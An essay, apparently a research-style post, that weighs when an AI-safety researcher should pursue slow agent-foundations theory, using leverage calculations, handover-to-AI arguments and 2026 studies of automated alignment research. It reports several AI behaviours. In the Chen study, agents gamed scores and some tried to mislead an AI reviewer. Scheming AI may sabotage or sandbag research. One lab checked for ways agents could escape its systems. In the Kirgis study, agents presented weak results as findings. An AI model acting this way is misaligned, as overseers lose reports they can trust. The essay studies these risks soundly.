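- Researchers and policy specialists who know the field well and can start at once should focus on short timelines if they work on preventing a takeover. Skilled people will be scarce if AI comes soon, so the authors think such a person could plausibly clear the 30–50% hurdle.
- Funders should look closer to 2035. A funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two, because new projects and new researchers need time.
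- People who try to improve the future that follows a successful transition should tentatively focus on dates such as 2045. Their work has value only if no takeover happens, and the authors think a takeover is less likely if AI comes late.

A theory of agency meant to keep AI under control is part of the work on preventing a takeover, for which they favour timelines of two to ten years. A method ready in January 2033 would be too late for their 2027 scenario but in good time for 2035. Their advice is therefore a somewhat stronger reason for a funder to pay for the programme than for a versatile researcher to work on it. A researcher who is good only at theory has no strong reason to follow advice meant for people who can help immediately.

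The authors warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have led them to rank 2027 highest. They had first expected the longest timeline to have the best future, and changed their minds partly because they had not fully considered how much influence China might have by then. They think the general point about multiplying by the value of the future matters more than the numbers, and that seems right. A factor of 1.3 or 1.5 is small compared with the other estimates of leverage. The median answers that Cotton-Barratt collected in 2015 implied a factor of 15 in favour of early arrival, although he counted any arrival before 2035 as early.

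### Playing to your outs

Greenblatt thinks work has more leverage in dangerous scenarios, but this can be true only up to a point, because more work achieves nothing in a hopeless situation. In one such extreme case, the spending model's best strategy was to save for late arrival. Some people who are very pessimistic about early arrival also choose work aimed at futures in which AI comes late.

This argument takes its name from card games. A player who is far behind will usually lose even if she plays each turn well, so she works out which cards could still win her the game, called her *outs*, and plays as if she will draw one. Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, recommends the same attitude to people who think humanity will probably fail to make AI safe. Delaney applies it to timelines. If someone thinks catastrophe is very likely, most of the futures without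 one may be those in which transformative AI arrives late.

A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose that more preparation raises the chance of success, *p*, along a logistic curve, which is S-shaped like the one in the model of how fast funders should spend. A small amount of extra work then raises the chance in proportion to

p × (1 − p),

which is largest when *p* is 50% and almost nothing when success is nearly impossible or nearly certain. If the same work moves people equally far along the curve in both cases, three invented sets of beliefs give very different results:

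| | Chance of success if AI comes early | Chance of success if AI comes late | Leverage, early ÷ late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 1% | 30% | 0.05 |
| In between | 40% | 70% | 1.1 |
| Optimist | 80% | 97% | 5.5 |

The pessimist should give late arrival about twenty times more weight than its probability alone would justify, while the optimist should give extra weight to early arrival, for the reason Delaney calls firefighting. The same curve supports both arguments, and which one applies depends on how likely success is if AI comes soon. This may be why Greenblatt says his claim about risk is sensitive to his own views on how large the risk is.

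One weakness of the pessimist's argument is that it needs the chance of success in the early case to be very low. If she thinks it is 10% instead of 1%, the early case has 0.43 times the leverage of the late one, and a higher probability of early arrival can easily make up for that. People often say that failure is nearly certain when they mean only that it is likely, and here that difference determines whether the argument holds.

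Long timelines may also depend on people working to delay AI. *When you plan according to your AI timelines* applies a version of this argument to one person's plans. It gives a 70% chance that AI much more powerful than human civilisation arrives within 20 years, but suggests planning around a median of about 30 years, because that is roughly the median among the futures that turn out well. It estimates that in more than 80% of those futures, people gain at least five extra years, either by agreeing to hold off or by using a limited AI to help them negotiate for time. Because someone has to secure that delay, the argument supports urgent work on slowing AI development at least as much as it supports slow theory. A theorist can reasonably rely on others to do that work, but she should then account for the chance that they fail.

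A researcher who plans for the futures that turn out well can make a subtler mistake, because those futures may turn out well when AI is easier to make safe than people feared, in which case nobody needed the theoretical safety work. Her work matters to the extent that it changes the chance of success in each future, and she can't work that out just from knowing which futures turn out well.

Ladish himself warns against basing plans on "comfortable improbabilities". He thinks it is fine to work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts may well fail, but not to assume that a clever scheme will succeed because the alternative is unpleasant. The danger grows with each assumption. If a theorist plans only for late arrival, which she thinks has a 30% chance, and also assumes that companies will then adopt her theory, with another 30% chance, she is planning for 9% of futures. She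 can easily do this without noticing, especially if those are the futures in which she gets to do the work she enjoys.

Delaney weighs these considerations without a formula and finds the reasons to focus on short timelines a bit stronger. He suggests planning for about the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving. That date is early 2029 on Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, four years before the theory programme finishes, and early 2033 on Ord's, almost exactly when it finishes. Delaney calls his rule very simplistic. He thinks even people who share a forecast should specialise, with staff at AI companies preparing for very early dates and high-school students for later ones.

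### Levin's calculation

Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026), published in Multiplier, the newsletter of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), combines the timing of decisions with leverage. Levin objects to treating a timeline as a deadline after which nothing matters, because people will make important decisions about AI both before and after it automates research, and have probably made some already. He therefore starts from *decision importance*, the share of all important decisions about AI that falls in a given period.

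The shares come from Greenblatt, who roughly endorsed them in a conversation with Levin. On this estimate, 15% of the importance of decisions falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. This is noticeably later than Greenblatt's forecast for full automation, because many of the decisions come after full automation. For instance, if people avoid the worst dangers, they still have to decide how to use AI to improve and expand civilisation.

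Levin then multiplies each share by leverage. He counts work for the period before 2029 three times as much as work for 2029–2036, and work for the period after 2036 one third as much. The products add up to 103.3, so he scales them down to add up to 100%.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
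| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

His example is someone who could take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. In this simplified case, she contributes nothing while she studies, then is 40% more effective every year until the end of 2036. If she plans for a single date, the end of 2033, seven years of ordinary work and five years at 1.4 times the effect come to the same total.

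Counting only decision importance, she loses the 15 points before 2029 by taking the degree but gains 40% of the following 45 points, or 18, so she should take it. With leverage included, she loses 44 points and gains only about 17. Levin concludes that it is better to start sooner with less training, just as it is better to arrive at a fire at once with a weaker hose. He still thinks a master's could be right for some people, and he is unsure whether the field's current division of effort is far from what his numbers imply.

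The same weights can replace the survival probability in the six-year example. The theory is ready in January 2033, so it can help only with decisions from then on, while the monitoring tool can help with all of them. Let *W* be the weight of the decisions from 2033 on. The theory is then worth M × W and the tool is worth 1, so the break-even ratio is 1/W.

Without leverage, W is 20% + 40% = 60% and the break-even ratio is about 1.7. With Levin's leverage, W is 32% and the ratio is about 3.1. At *M* = 3, the theory is worth 1.8 times as much as the tool if leverage is ignored, and slightly less than the tool if it is included.

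The 60% figure is more favourable to slow research than Greenblatt's own forecast of full automation, which gives an S below 50%. This is because Levin's method gives credit to a theory that arrives after automation if people still have important decisions to make. That may be too generous to a theory of how to build safe AI, because some of the decisions after 2036 will be about how to share wealth or govern new settlements in space, and neither the theory nor the tool would help much with those. If such decisions account for half of the decision importance after 2036, excluding them raises the ratio from 1.7 to 2.0 without leverage and from 3.1 to 3.6 with it.

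Another problem with Levin's method is that it applies the factor of three to every decision made before 2029, while the arguments for leverage are about worlds in which AI arrives early. If AI automates research in 2028, many crucial decisions would fall in 2030, and work for those might deserve extra weight too. That would raise the weight of the years 2029–2032, which the theory misses, and make the programme harder to justify.

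### How much depends on the leverage figures

Levin took his leverage figures from an internal survey that Coefficient Giving conducted in 2024. The survey asked a slightly different question, and he describes his use of its median answers as crude. He says the figures may be completely wrong, although he finds the arguments for higher ratios about as good as those for lower ones. The figures are the opinions of people at one grant-maker, given before most of the progress that has since shortened forecasts. They therefore have the weakest support of his inputs, though they affect his result the most.

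Greenblatt's decision importance can stay fixed while the leverage varies:

| Leverage before 2029 | Leverage 2029–2036 | Leverage after 2036 | Weight from 2033 on | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 46% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 32% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 22% | 4.6 |

The top row is for someone who plays to her outs, and the third is for someone who expects an AI winter to leave late work as neglected as work for the early 2030s. If leverage falls by the same factor at each step, as it does in Levin's figures, a theory with an *M* of 3 breaks even when that factor is about 2.9. Levin's factor is 3. Opinion surveys aren't precise enough to distinguish 2.9 from 3, so his calculation doesn't settle the choice for a researcher with this *M*. It does settle the choice for researchers with more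 extreme views. A researcher whose theory would be worth ten times as much as the tool should start it on any row of the table, and one whose theory would be worth the same as the tool should never start it.

MacAskill and Taylor's correction makes little difference here. Suppose their 2027 scenario represents the years before 2029, their 2035 scenario represents 2029–2036 and their 2045 scenario represents later years. Multiplying Levin's weights by the value of the future then changes the break-even ratio from 3.1 to 3.2 with Taylor's estimates and to 2.9 with MacAskill's. The correction raises the weight of both 2033–2036, which the theory can influence, and 2029–2032, which it can't. For this programme, a better estimate of leverage would be far more useful than a better estimate of how good the future will be.

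The ratio falls from 3.1 to about 2.65 if a third of the importance before 2029 belongs to decisions made by January 2027, because neither the theory nor the tool can affect those decisions. Newer forecasts could change the ratio more, since Levin relied on Greenblatt's views from before METR's November investigation. If the shares were now, for illustration, 30%, 30%, 15% and 25%, the break-even ratio would be 2.5 without leverage and 6.1 with Levin's figures. A forecast of earlier arrival weakens the case for the theory because it moves importance to earlier decisions, which also carry the most leverage.

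Levin also distinguishes his student from a researcher whose work is aimed at AI arriving late. The degree and the research both lose value because late work is less neglected. But the student can choose a job in 2029 that fits the world at that time, while the researcher has to guess in 2027 what the AI of the 2030s will be like, and she may guess wrong. Using a single leverage figure for both therefore overstates the value of the research.

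Let *h* be the chance that the theory applies to the AI systems people actually build. The theory is then worth M × W × h, and the break-even ratio becomes

1/(W × h).

With Levin's weights, the ratio rises from 3.1 to 4.4 if *h* is 70%, and to 6.2 if it is 50%. If a researcher's estimate of *M* already allows for this risk, subtracting it again would count it twice. General theory should have a higher *h* than a six-year study of today's models. But a theory general enough to cover every possible AI can be of little use to engineers working on a particular one, so a higher *h* may come with a lower *M*.

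## The argument that AI systems can finish what people start

In all the calculations so far, the theory programme is worth nothing if the milestone arrives before the researcher finishes. In April 2025, Nesov argued that this undervalues slow research, because people could hand unfinished work over to AI systems that continue it. His argument has four steps:

1. Before takeoff, or early in it, AI systems will become able to do alignment research, at first with human help and later alone.
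2. People can direct these systems towards any research agenda that already exists, however incomplete. Where no agenda exists, they have to rely more completely on the AI's own judgement about what to study.
3. The better people understand a line of research, the better they can direct AI systems along it and judge whether it deserves the effort.
4. Partial progress before takeoff is therefore valuable, even if people working alone would need decades to make the research practical.

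Nesov thinks this holds even for someone who gives little weight to long timelines. He applies it mainly to agent foundations and decision theory.

The argument shows that unfinished work has some value, but not how much. Kabir Kumar, a reader of the post, suggested that a more accurate title would say that long-horizon research is valuable for prompting future AIs. A researcher who accepts this should care less about how many theorems she has proved by 2030 and more about whether someone else could continue from her notes.

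### How much an unfinished programme is worth

The *salvage share*, *s*, is the fraction of a finished programme's value that its unfinished work keeps if the milestone comes first. The expected value of the six-year programme becomes

M × [S + s(1 − S)],

so the break-even ratio is 1/[S + s(1 − S)]. On Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, S is 37%. The ratio then falls from 2.7 to 2.3 if s is 10%, and to 1.5 if s is 50%.

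| Survival probability (S) | s = 0 | s = 10% | s = 25% | s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (Ord) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 37% (Kokotajlo, early 2026) | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 18% (low estimate after November's forecasts) | 5.6 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Near 0 | no finite value | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The salvage share, s, hardly matters to someone who agrees with Ord, but it can determine whether the programme is worthwhile for someone who expects AI soon. If S is 18% and M is 3, the programme breaks even when s is about 19%. If S is near zero, M has to be above 1/s for the programme to be worthwhile, so the argument works only if the salvage share is large or the theory is extremely valuable.

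The salvage share should include only the difference her work makes. Suppose AI systems would have a 30% chance of completing the theory in time if they started from her notes, and a 20% chance if they started from nothing. Her notes then add 10 percentage points. Another reader, Knight Lee, asked whether early human progress would matter at all for ideas that only a superintelligence could complete. It probably would not matter much. A head start is most useful to AI that can continue a line of research but would not have found or chosen it alone.

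The value of unfinished work also depends on when it is interrupted. If the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within five years, and the yearly chance stays constant until it arrives, an arrival during the six-year programme comes after 2.6 years on average. On Altair's schedule, the researcher would have published nothing by then. If the salvageable value rises steadily from zero on the first day to half the programme's value on the last, s averages only about 22%.

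For her to get even this much, somebody has to direct AI systems to her agenda, and the systems have to produce correct work that people can recognise as correct, and finish it in time. If each of these three steps has a 50% chance given the ones before it, s is at most 12.5%. For s to reach 50%, each step needs about an 80% chance.

A test could narrow this range. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests taking the notes, meeting records and code from completed research projects and measuring how well AI agents continue the work compared with people. If researchers also gave some agents only the first year's records and others none, the differences in performance would show how much each year of human work had contributed. This would come close to measuring the salvage share, at least for projects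 that people completed.

### Whether theory is still the best use of her time

Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, thinks short timelines probably reduce the usefulness of long-horizon research by a factor of ten. He accepts that a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing for a future AI researcher, but asks how much better, and what else people could have done with the time.

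His estimate applies to timelines of months or a few years, so it corresponds roughly to an s of 10%. The whole programme would lose nine tenths of its value only if S were near zero. When S is 37%, an s of 10% leaves the programme with 43% of the value it would have if it were certain to finish. But Charbel-Raphaël does not explain where the factor of ten comes from, and Nesov gives no number.

Charbel-Raphaël's point about opportunity cost is harder to answer. Time spent on theory could instead go to monitoring, the safety of systems that companies are about to release, or policy. The break-even ratio already includes a fast alternative, but that alternative may be worth more if AI comes soon. If the monitoring tool is worth three times as much when the milestone comes first, the ratio at S = 37% and s = 10% rises from 2.3 to 5.2. If the salvaged theory is also worth three times as much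 then, the ratio is 4.0. A researcher with an M of 3 should choose the tool in either case.

The tool could also make handovers more successful. A company that can tell when an AI system is cheating in its research will get more trustworthy work from it on every agenda, including theory. Work on monitoring may therefore raise the salvage share of other research too.

Charbel-Raphaël also worries that agent foundations research may be heading in the wrong direction, in which case handing it to AI systems would entrench bad ideas and the salvage share would be negative. He suggests giving future AI systems less but better guidance, perhaps on methods and how to verify results.

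Bowkis and colleagues support this worry with a historical example. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, with little evidence, that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Science usually corrects such mistakes because people keep testing one another's ideas. AI systems might test ideas much faster, but an 18-month takeoff leaves little time to correct such a mistake if the necessary experiment is slow or dangerous.

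His last objection is that theorists have an obvious motive to believe Nesov, whose argument implies that they can carry on with slow research even if AI is coming soon. Another reader dismissed the argument as mere comfort. A motive does not make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for signs that someone who accepts it has thought it through, such as a change of plan. Clear problem statements, explanations of failed attempts and ways to check answers matter more if AI systems will take over the work. If a theorist accepts the argument but does not change her plan for 2027, she may only have found a new reason to do what she already wanted to do.

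### Who would direct AI systems to the agenda

In the top-rated reply to Nesov, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that AI agents will continue a research agenda only if somebody decides they should. The decision could be made by the leaders of an AI company, or by AI agents those leaders defer to. If the leaders do not respect a line of research, their agents will probably never work on it. Jurkovic therefore thinks researchers should put a lot of effort into building credibility and developing a widely accepted account of how their work would help.

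Jurkovic also expects a period in which agents are very good at carrying out research but poor at managing it. Companies would then want human experts to supervise many of them, and would be more likely to hire people with recognised credentials or good relations with the company. They might not ask an independent theorist with neither for help, even though her help would be most useful then.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that company leaders are unlikely to matter much. No company had a lasting lead over the others, and the best models did not stay private for long. As long as one leading company sells access, outsiders can direct nearly the best AI to any agenda they like. He thinks researchers should learn to use AI systems well for research instead of trying to persuade executives.

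Lucas Teixeira objected that companies control the computing power. He expects them to use much more of it on their own projects once AI can automate research, which would leave outsiders behind. Wentworth answered that several companies have plenty of computing power and outsiders need only one of them to sell. He also doubted that computing power limits alignment research. He may be right about a theorist who needs a few AI assistants to discuss definitions with, but his view is less plausible if the work requires thousands of agents to explore different approaches.

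Thane Ruthenis argued that every company might stop selling at about the same time, because a model that is extremely useful for cyberattacks could bring its maker lawsuits and political pressure. Companies might then restrict such a model to large, vetted customers. He also doubted that the lack of a lasting lead would remain reassuring. A company 90 days ahead of its rivals has only a slightly better model while progress is slow, but during a fast takeoff, 90 days could separate models as different as GPT-2 and GPT-4.

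Events in 2026 partly support Ruthenis. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (The Indian Express) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of users. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models by the end of November. Wentworth could still be right if other companies sell models that are nearly as good. But a theorist can no longer assume that she will be able to buy access to the best AI systems for research when she needs them, so Jurkovic's advice about credibility looks better now than it did in 2025. She can follow Wentworth's advice too, since learning to work with today's models prepares her whether or not she gets that access.

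### Whether people could trust the result

Even if AI systems continue the agenda, people have to know whether the work is right. One reader of Nesov remarked that the whole idea depends on trusting the future AI researcher. Another thought this hopeless, because the AI people would ask for help would itself be misaligned.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful, but expects some kinds of work to be much easier to check than others. In *number-go-up* research, people check whether a measured score improved. In *normal science*, they use experiments or mathematics, and Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record of judging such work. In *conceptual research*, such as philosophy, people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and their record is much weaker.

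Developing a theory of agency takes both mathematical and conceptual research. Suppose an AI researcher proposes a definition of "optimiser" and proves that any system fitting it has a certain detectable property. A computer can check the proof, but not whether the definition covers the systems people fear. If it doesn't, the theorem is still correct, but engineers who rely on it will be wrong about their system. Agent foundations researchers have also found the conceptual research slowest, so the work that most needs help from AI may be the hardest to hand over.

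Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could cause a disaster even if no AI system is *scheming* (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. Where human judgement is unreliable, the training rewards work that looks right, and the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. AI systems may also make mistakes unlike human ones, or use arguments that nobody can follow.

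Copies of one AI system are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten rest on one shared assumption that has a 30% chance of being false, the chance is 30%. Bowkis and colleagues warn that someone who overlooks a shared assumption like this could confidently release a dangerous model, even though each paper's stated uncertainty was correct.

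A scheming AI, meaning one that deliberately misleads its supervisors, may sabotage the research or do worse work than it could. Carlsmith thinks people might still get useful results from such an AI when experiments or formal proofs can confirm them, though he finds relying on one frightening and wants this to be temporary at most. He is less optimistic about getting conceptual work from it.

Carlsmith proposes automating research in stages. AI systems would first do a huge amount of experimental work, including tests of how well people can detect bad research and scheming. This work would improve the methods that people then use to check conceptual research. He also thinks human checking need not delay everything, because people could read the research as it appears and intervene only when they find a problem.

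This plan seems sensible, but it leaves conceptual research until last, when the least time is left. The AI systems that help with safety will also speed up capability research. In a comment in *can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader argues that capability research may be easier to automate, because developers can measure success by something as objective as revenue and try again after a failure. People have to rely on their own fallible judgement to assess alignment, and some failures would be permanent. If the reader is right, AI will speed up conceptual safety research less than it speeds up the arrival of transformative AI.

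### How long takeoff has to be

Suppose a theory still needs 20 years of work at human pace when takeoff begins, and AI systems can do 80% of that work ten times faster. The other 20% stays at human speed because people have to invent, discuss or check something. The fast part takes 16/10 = 1.6 years and the slow part takes 4, so the theory takes 5.6 years. Even if AI systems did the fast part instantly, the theory would still take 4 years.

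If people complete half of the human-speed part before takeoff, the remaining time falls to 1.6 + 2 = 3.6 years. Spending those two years of human work on the fast part instead would save only 0.2 years. Work done in advance therefore saves ten times as much time when it goes into the part that AI cannot speed up.

| Time available during takeoff | No advance work (5.6 years) | Half of the human-speed part done (3.6 years) |
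|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Too late | Too late |
| 18 months plus one extra year | Too late | Too late |
| 18 months plus two extra years | Too late | About five weeks late |
| 4 years | Too late | In time |
| 4 years plus two extra years | In time | In time |

An 18-month takeoff is too short for this theory even if people finish the human-speed part in advance, because the fast part alone takes 1.6 years. For research that is decades from completion, Nesov's argument therefore depends on a long takeoff or on AI that is much more than ten times as fast as people, though it does not depend on a long wait before takeoff. David Manheim, who strongly agreed with Nesov, also thinks superintelligence could be far away even if some early form of general AI arrives soon. In that case, slow theory would have many years to benefit from AI help.

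The six-year programme is better placed because less of it remains. If the milestone comes 2.6 years into the programme, 3.4 years of work are left. With the same division between fast and slow work, AI systems and people could finish in about 11 months. If half of the work stays at human speed, they need about 22 months, which is too long for an 18-month takeoff. To finish in time, they can leave at most about 38% of the work at human speed. A theorist whose remaining work is mostly proofs might finish in time, but one who is still looking for the right definitions probably would not.

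These times are optimistic. They are based on AI systems starting on the first day of takeoff and working ten times faster from then on. In Gan's model, even capability research reaches a tenfold speed-up only at the end. The times also leave out how long a company would need to apply the finished theory.

### Slowdowns as extra research time

People could also make takeoff longer, or delay it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should slow down. He thinks an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies use the time to advance alignment.

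In the 20-year example, two extra years before takeoff would let people complete half of the human-speed part, so the work left for takeoff would take 3.6 years instead of 5.6. Extending an 18-month takeoff by two years would provide 3.5 years. Even with both delays, the theory would be about five weeks late.

Amodei thinks the same delay would have achieved little in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a good reason for experimental researchers to prefer extra time now. It applies less to agent foundations, which hardly uses current models. Two more years of human thought would have been just as useful to theorists in 2023. The difference for them is that AI can now do part of the work.

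The pauses that companies actually made in 2026 were much shorter than a year:

- OpenAI paused training for a little more than two weeks in the summer. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company moved resources towards safety, so this pause probably added some research time.
- OpenAI paused again in September, for 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it spent the time looking for ways in which AI agents could escape from its research systems and repairing the weaknesses it found. It had also stopped internal use of its frontier models, so its safety researchers probably had less help from AI than usual.
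- Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow. Of the three, this delay added the most time for safety research.

Six weeks is enough for staff to fix software, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. But six weeks is far too short to help a theory that misses its deadline by two years. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei would use a slower pace for better operations, alignment, interpretability, and testing. A theory of agency could count as alignment, but a company that has to choose between it and the security of its own computers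 will probably choose security. A delay at one company also gives the field little extra time if competitors continue, which is partly why Amodei wants governments to coordinate the pace.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

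In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop because he thinks it is infeasible and does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The law he proposes would require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, waits of this length would add 12 to 18 months, which could provide most of the extra time he asked for in September. These totals are upper limits because a company could continue capability research with its previous model while it waits.

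The proposal suits handover well because, as Diario TI explains, a company could use the new model for safety work during the wait. If AI systems worked on theory ten times faster than people for the whole 12 to 18 months, they could do 10 to 15 of the 16 years of fast work in the example. People would get through only 1 to 1.5 of the 4 years of slow work. Extra time with AI help would therefore make the slow work even more of an obstacle.

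### Which parts to do first

The researcher should start with the work that AI will speed up least. In agent foundations, this is probably choosing concepts and stating problems precisely, because people have to agree that a definition captures what they care about. In some other fields, the work requires waiting. A reader of Nesov gave the example of ageing research, where scientists have to follow people for decades and AI cannot collect the data any faster.

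She should also work early on ways to check an answer. To test definitions of "optimiser", for example, she could collect simple systems that experts already agree on and record which ones contain an optimiser. Any definition that an AI later proposes would have to classify these systems correctly. The collection could not prove that a definition is right for advanced AI, but it would expose some bad definitions with little effort, and it would still be useful if her own theory were wrong.

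Researchers should also test their riskiest assumption early. A reader who posts as Mis-Understandings argued that if AI help is close, people most need a framework for verifying an approach and evidence about whether it can work at all. If a researcher finds in 2028 that her central idea fails, she can stop or warn others, and AI systems will not spend a short takeoff pursuing it. Charbel-Raphaël worries about entrenching bad ideas, and early testing is the best protection against that.

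A researcher whose work AI systems might finish should keep good records throughout. Carlsmith worries that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts for AI systems to learn from. Published papers usually leave out failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them, but a record of these could save an AI system from repeating the same failures.

Large software projects and long proofs from settled definitions can wait. Jurkovic recommends delaying engineering-heavy work until AI makes engineering easy. But he notes that such projects can also help outsiders see an agenda's value, so one convincing demonstration may be worth building early if it persuades a company to continue the research.

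The order of work can matter considerably for the six-year programme. With even odds of arrival within five years, S is 44% and the break-even ratio is 2.3 if unfinished work is worthless. The ratio falls to 1.8 if the salvageable value rises steadily to half of the total over six years. If the theorist does the most transferable work first and reaches that half by the end of the second year, s averages 39% and the ratio falls to 1.5. Even a steady rise overstates the early salvageable value of a programme that starts as slowly as Altair's, so a theorist who wants AI systems to finish her work would need to write for them from the start.

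## Tests of AI systems doing research

Good notes are useful only if AI systems can continue the work they describe. In 2026, several groups gave AI systems research tasks and measured how well the systems did. The results depended heavily on how easy it was to tell good research from bad.

Bowkis and colleagues call a research task *crisp* if it has a clear test of success, as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment does. A *fuzzy* task has no such test, although people may still judge it well. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can say exactly what makes it contain one. Other fuzzy tasks are *hard to supervise*, because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Examples include deciding how much a test on a safe model reveals about a dangerous one and deciding which lines of research deserve more effort.

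In agent foundations, proofs are crisp work, but choosing the definitions they start from is probably hard to supervise.

### Problems with a score

The most encouraging results come from well-defined tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could correct ten known faults in language models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistakes.

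For each fault, four agents surveyed the existing research. Five more agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it, and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks. It then shared the result with the other four and tried again.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

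(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

For example, if a model answered honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero overall. They kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

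For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It raised that version's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% the released model reached after Anthropic's full alignment training. This resembles the plan to use one generation of AI to align the next, although the score covers only the same ten faults.

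Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In two thirds of these cases, an agent had only resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved proposals. None of these methods became a reported result. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that did might have succeeded.

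Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety also proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The contest was uneven because each person had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison either. The agents were much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person.

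### Whether a human head start helped

Another part of the same study comes closer to measuring the salvage share, the fraction of a programme's value that survives if AI systems have to finish it. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Agents given an idea had to implement it faithfully and then improve it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The two groups did about equally well.

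The salvage share counts only the difference that a person's work makes, and here the human ideas made almost none, because the agents could do the research without them. Training methods that a researcher devises in 2027 for a well-measured fault would therefore probably keep little of their value after a handover.

Applying this result to a six-year theory programme would be a mistake, because each human idea represented at most eight hours of work and both groups of agents read the same survey of earlier human research. In a test on one fault, agents with the survey closed 29.4% of the gap, while agents without it closed 20.7%, even though they could still search the web. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, an organised account of what people already know is more useful to agents than one more suggestion about what to try.

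The agents also tended to choose methods that were already popular. When they worked on AI models' habit of agreeing with users' mistakes, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, which already dominated the literature. This is sensible for a well-studied fault. But few people work on agent foundations, so agents like these would probably not choose it unless somebody directed them to it. A theorist's notes could therefore make more difference there than the human ideas did in this study, if the agents can continue the work at all.

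People had already defined these ten faults and built the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. When a fault has no benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. Agent foundations research has a similar problem, since nobody has a way to score a definition of "optimiser".

### Questions without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on questions of this kind. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

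They rejected both papers, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and had proposed research directions much like the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or invented, decided the ideas had failed, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They finished with more than half the money unspent.

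Other AI systems also reviewed the agents' work and pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.

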